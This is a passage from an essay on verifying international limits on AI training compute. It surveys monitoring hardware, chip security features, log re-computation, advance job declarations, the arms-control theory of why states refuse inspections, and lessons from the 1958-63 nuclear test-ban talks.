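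Harack and colleagues suggest putting recording devices in the network equipment to show that the logs are complete. Each device would make a commitment to all the traffic that passes through it, and inspectors would make sure that no other network equipment was in use. The devices could use older chips, which both sides can inspect or manufacture together. They think the devices might take only several months to design, build and deploy, but leave open how much a large installation would cost and how long it would take.

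Overall, they judge that states cannot verify rules about data-centre computation today but could do so after five years of serious effort, counted from when governments start paying for the work. They deliberately made unfavourable assumptions, including that training across many sites works well and that armed forces use the chips for secret work. Their forecast still depends on equipment that engineers have yet to build at this scale.

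### Security features built into chips

If a chip could reliably report what it had done, inspectors would need fewer logs and visits. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary features. Each chip has a secret key fused into it at the factory. It can check that its basic software is genuine and issue a signed report about what it is running. Cloud companies use these features for "confidential computing", which keeps a customer's data hidden even from the company that owns the machine.

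*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies two problems with using chips' confidential computing features to verify a treaty. The H100's version did not support work spread across many chips, which all large training runs require, although Nvidia had said it would add this in a later generation. Nvidia also designed the features for shared cloud computers, where the main threat comes through software, whereas a state that cheats would have the chip in its own laboratory and could attack the hardware directly. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, an Intel technology with a similar purpose.

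Another option is a meter that counts operations. The H100 has counters for this, but they are debugging tools that firmware can access, and an owner might falsify them. One proposed replacement would scatter 10,000 tiny security blocks across each chip, taking up less than 1 per cent of its area. Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and enough of the new chips would be in use four years later. If work began in January 2027, the meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

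Retrofitting existing chips would be faster. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years, then attach it to those chips. The processor would sit with the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. It could compare the chip's memory with the declared work.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends holding these devices to the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which is that tampering should leave evidence. They do not have to be unbreakable, because although a state laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits with an ion beam, doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. Sabotage during design or manufacture is a bigger danger, because it could put the same hidden flaw into every chip.

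Washington and Beijing would each suspect the other of doing that. Aarne and Petrie mention longstanding speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest fitting each device with two security processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Alternatively, each side could build the protective enclosures for the other's chips.

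Another proposal is to take apart and test one in every 1,000 finished devices. If an attacker had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 100 tampered devices, the chance falls below 10 per cent. Such testing is still useful against a state planning a large secret training run, which needs many chips, but not against a spy trying to copy one model out of a data centre, who might need only one tampered device.

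Harack and colleagues prefer monitoring devices placed outside the AI chip. Inspectors cannot check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, and its designers have commercial reasons to keep the design secret. Their preference seems right for the next few years, since off-chip devices can also monitor chips that are already in use.

Inspectors can talk to people long before any of this hardware is ready. If an engineer says the cluster spent all November on a secret project, but the log shows it serving a chatbot, inspectors have a reason to re-examine that month. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective and argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. Harack and colleagues consider personnel too unreliable, and too great a security risk, for an agreement to depend on them alone. Both views can be right, because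 interviews are good for finding the blocks of a log that are worth re-computing, and a false accusation does little harm if re-computation can disprove it.

### What a perfect log leaves undecided

Suppose all these checks work and the two sides agree on every fact about November. The operator used 900,000 chip-hours on the 10,000 chips to generate solutions to mathematical problems, and stored the solutions. The operator calls this inference. The other side calls it the first half of a reinforcement-learning run and wants to count it towards the cap. The log shows how many operations the chips performed, but whether those operations were "training" depends on the agreement's definition.

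Negotiators can require each party to declare the type of every large computing job in advance, so that it reveals how it interprets the agreement before the work starts. The list of types should include those whose status under the agreement is unclear. It might distinguish answers for users from answers stored for later training, and fine-tuning from merging two models. The operator would then have to choose a label for its mathematical solutions while its rival could still object.

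A dishonest operator that files the job as "answers for users" and trains on the same answers in June has made a false statement of fact to conceal a violation, and can no longer claim to be reading a definition narrowly. Inspectors could find evidence of this if the operator had to make a separate commitment to every stored answer, because they could then check in the neutral data centre whether those answers appear in the June training data. One commitment for the whole file would not be enough, because changing a single character would produce a different string.

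Each declaration should also name the model the job starts from. A government that splits one large run into a hundred small ones would then have to file a hundred linked declarations, and the other parties would learn how it counts runs well before it passed the cap.

Advance declarations carry a legal risk, because a government could treat the other parties' silence as consent. It might declare small, doubtful computing jobs under a classification that suits it, then cite them later to defend a large one. The agreement should therefore state that failing to object to a classification does not mean accepting it. Declarations would also reveal to a rival what a laboratory intends to do next month, which is one reason governments may refuse to make them.

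### Why states refuse useful monitoring

States have often refused inspections that would have made a desirable agreement possible. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating alone cannot explain this, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side look. But inspectors learn other things too. Those who visit a military base to look for banned missiles also find out how to attack it. An agreement works only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating but not so much that the monitoring side gains a dangerous advantage.

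They formalise this as bargaining between a state that might arm and another that watches it. When the state admits no inspectors, an agreement can hold if and only if

> δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a failed attempt. *S* is the value the two states can share by keeping the agreement rather than returning to conflict, *G* is what the cheat gains by arming compared with being caught, *k* is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheat risks losing, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

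Suppose λ is 0.1 and satellites and spies give a τ of 0.2. The term in square brackets is then 0.28. If inspections raised τ to 0.8, the term would rise to 0.82, making cheating far less attractive. But in the model, inspections can also improve the watching state's prospects in a war or arms race and worsen the other state's. If they shift the balance far enough, the watching state may prefer to break the agreement and use what it has learned. In the worst cases, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

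Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three arms races that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. But the great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

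Jane Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, have since asked which technologies make the trade-off worst. They look at distinguishability (how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses) and integration (how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology). Inspectors need to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recounts their comparison of missiles in silos, which are easy to identify from outside, with biotechnology, in which the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

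AI software seems to do badly on both measures, since the same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and both already use such models. Hardware is easier to deal with. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are physical installations that draw power and depend on a narrow supply chain, but one cluster may serve a chatbot, a laboratory and an intelligence agency in the same week. Inspectors who check a training run there could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computers and where its bottlenecks are.

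Governments can change where a technology falls on these scales. In the early 1960s American analysts struggled to tell Soviet missiles apart from space rockets, which used the same boosters and launch sites. By the 1970s most of the missiles were in silos, which made them easy to distinguish from space rockets. For AI, Harack and colleagues advise states to keep data centres away from sensitive military equipment so that later inspections reveal less. A state could go further and put its secret work in separate clusters, but it would then want to exempt those clusters from inspection altogether.

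### Three inspections or seven

Even if engineers could measure exactly how much each check proves and reveals, governments would still have to decide how much proof is enough. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this between 1958 and 1963, when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors.

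The main dispute was over how many visits to allow each year. In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three and the United States suggested 20, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its proposal in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to accept what he took to be an American offer of two to four. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, said that he had mentioned eight to ten. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Dean had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union would go no higher than three.

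As Daley puts it, neither number, seven inspections or three, came from a scientist with a seismograph. Suppose that instruments recorded 70 unexplained tremors in a year and that one was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, seven visits would give them a 10 per cent chance of visiting the right one, and three visits about 4 per cent. Inspectors would have chosen sites more cleverly than that, but no calculation could show that one number was enough and the other wasn't. That depended on how much a few undetected tests would matter and how much a potential cheat feared being caught, and Kennedy's own advisers disagreed on these questions.

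Detection improved over these years, which probably helped the Americans reduce their demand for inspections. By March 1963 The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* could argue that their insistence on inspections looked unwarranted. But Kennedy's science adviser still thought that automatic stations could not replace inspections, because so little was known about Soviet earthquakes. Opponents of a ban could also point out that an explosion in a large underground cavity sends out a weaker signal. Daley, citing Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, notes that such objections can be technically sound and still serve people who would oppose any treaty.

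Coe and Vaynman think that domestic politics makes arms control difficult only because the trade-off between transparency and security is usually severe. That trade-off explains why Moscow wanted few inspections, but it explains less well why Moscow would accept three and not four, or why its offer went from three to none, back to three and then to none again. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British envoys that he would permit no inspections at all, according to a telegram quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. A compromise on five might therefore have collapsed too.

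The three governments settled for a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor without inspectors. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, points out that underground testing then became routine. Negotiators on AI could make the same choice by limiting only what satellites and sales records can reveal, which would let the rest of the competition continue inside the data centres.

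If states did attempt inspections, they would argue over how much checking is enough, a question engineers cannot settle for them. In the November example, repeating 30 blocks of the log gives 95 per cent confidence, and repeating 45 gives 99 per cent. Repeating the extra blocks takes very little computation, but each one sends another piece of the operator's code through the neutral data centre.

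### Separating compliance from secrets

Daley worries that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then demand more access, which increases the first government's fear of spying. Better AI can add to these problems, because software that can find a banned training run in the data can also find other information. A series of monthly reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The inspected state must also consider what future software could extract from data its rival has stored.

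His remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they are not entitled to know. The inspected party should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Before an agreement takes effect, a technical body would test how much information each device leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other sources.

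A neutral data centre could limit what monitoring reveals by reporting only whether a given month's log passed, instead of supplying hourly figures for power and chip use. But a failure reported without details would be hard to act on, because the accused government would call it a malfunction and refuse to open the records that might settle the matter. The agreement would need to say in advance which further details would be released after a failure and who may see them.

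Daley concedes that nobody has shown that filterability can work against a determined state. He cites recent research that measured and reduced leakage, but only in six narrow verification tasks, far short of a whole monitoring regime. The requirement also cannot control what intelligence agencies infer by other means. It would still improve on current practice if it let governments base their arguments about leaks on measurements rather than speculation.

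Timing is a further difficulty. Harack and colleagues suggest that states worried about security could delay verification until some time after the work is done, when the secrets are less valuable. Daley wants monitoring during training, because inspectors who discover a banned model after its owner has copied it can no longer prevent anything. A declared cluster of 10,000 H100s can reach MIRI's cap in three days, so monthly checks would come too late to stop a run, though they might deter one if the penalty were heavy enough.

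He would start joint tests before governments commit to positions. Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing methods that later went into the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Tests for AI would need much shorter cycles and could perhaps begin as unofficial exercises. The testers should agree on assumptions about what a cheat can do and publish ranges of uncertainty, which would make it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever an agreement is close.

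### The case that verification is impossible

Dodge and Hochberg think such work is wasted. In the AI-drafted part of their paper, they call meaningful verification against an adversary "almost impossible". They argue that a model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a phishing campaign within hours, with no change that an inspector could see. They add that chip-hours, trained models and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings".

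Dodge and Hochberg appear to be wrong about chip-hours. A declared data centre has a known number of chips, each with a maximum speed, and the sampling calculation shows that inspectors could check a month's work by repeating a tiny part of it. Inspectors still lack equipment that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues agree that states could not verify such rules today, but they attribute this to missing hardware that governments could build. Dodge and Hochberg do not discuss neutral data centres, cryptographic commitments or re-computation, so they give no reason to think these would fail.

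Their example of the brief and the phishing campaign is stronger because it concerns the use of existing models. MIRI's draft does not cap that use, partly because monitoring it would be so intrusive. Harack and colleagues are similarly pessimistic about AI in weapons, where they expect verification to remain limited even after five years of effort. A rule that humans must approve military decisions, such as the one Trump and Xi reportedly discussed in Shenzhen, would also be hard to verify.

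Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China would sign an agreement in order to break it. They expect American courts and regulators to make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They cite China's record on trade agreements, Soviet violations of arms-control treaties and German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles. The asymmetry is a real concern, since an American laboratory has more reason to fear government lawyers, journalists and its own employees than a Chinese one does.

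But this is an argument for inspections, which exist because the parties do not trust each other. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement with good enough monitoring holds even if one side would like to cheat. Versailles is also a poor example for the argument. Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that the other countries knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond, so better verification would have made little difference. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was another violation that the other side detected early.

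They believe that the United States is ahead and that China wants an agreement mainly to slow it down. This is the hardest part of their case to answer, and it has little to do with verification. Daley accepts a version of it. He agrees that if a large enough lead in AI gives the leader a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader has no reason to accept even a system that only provides warning. His proposal assumes that neither government is confident of such a lead, but he does not claim to have shown this.
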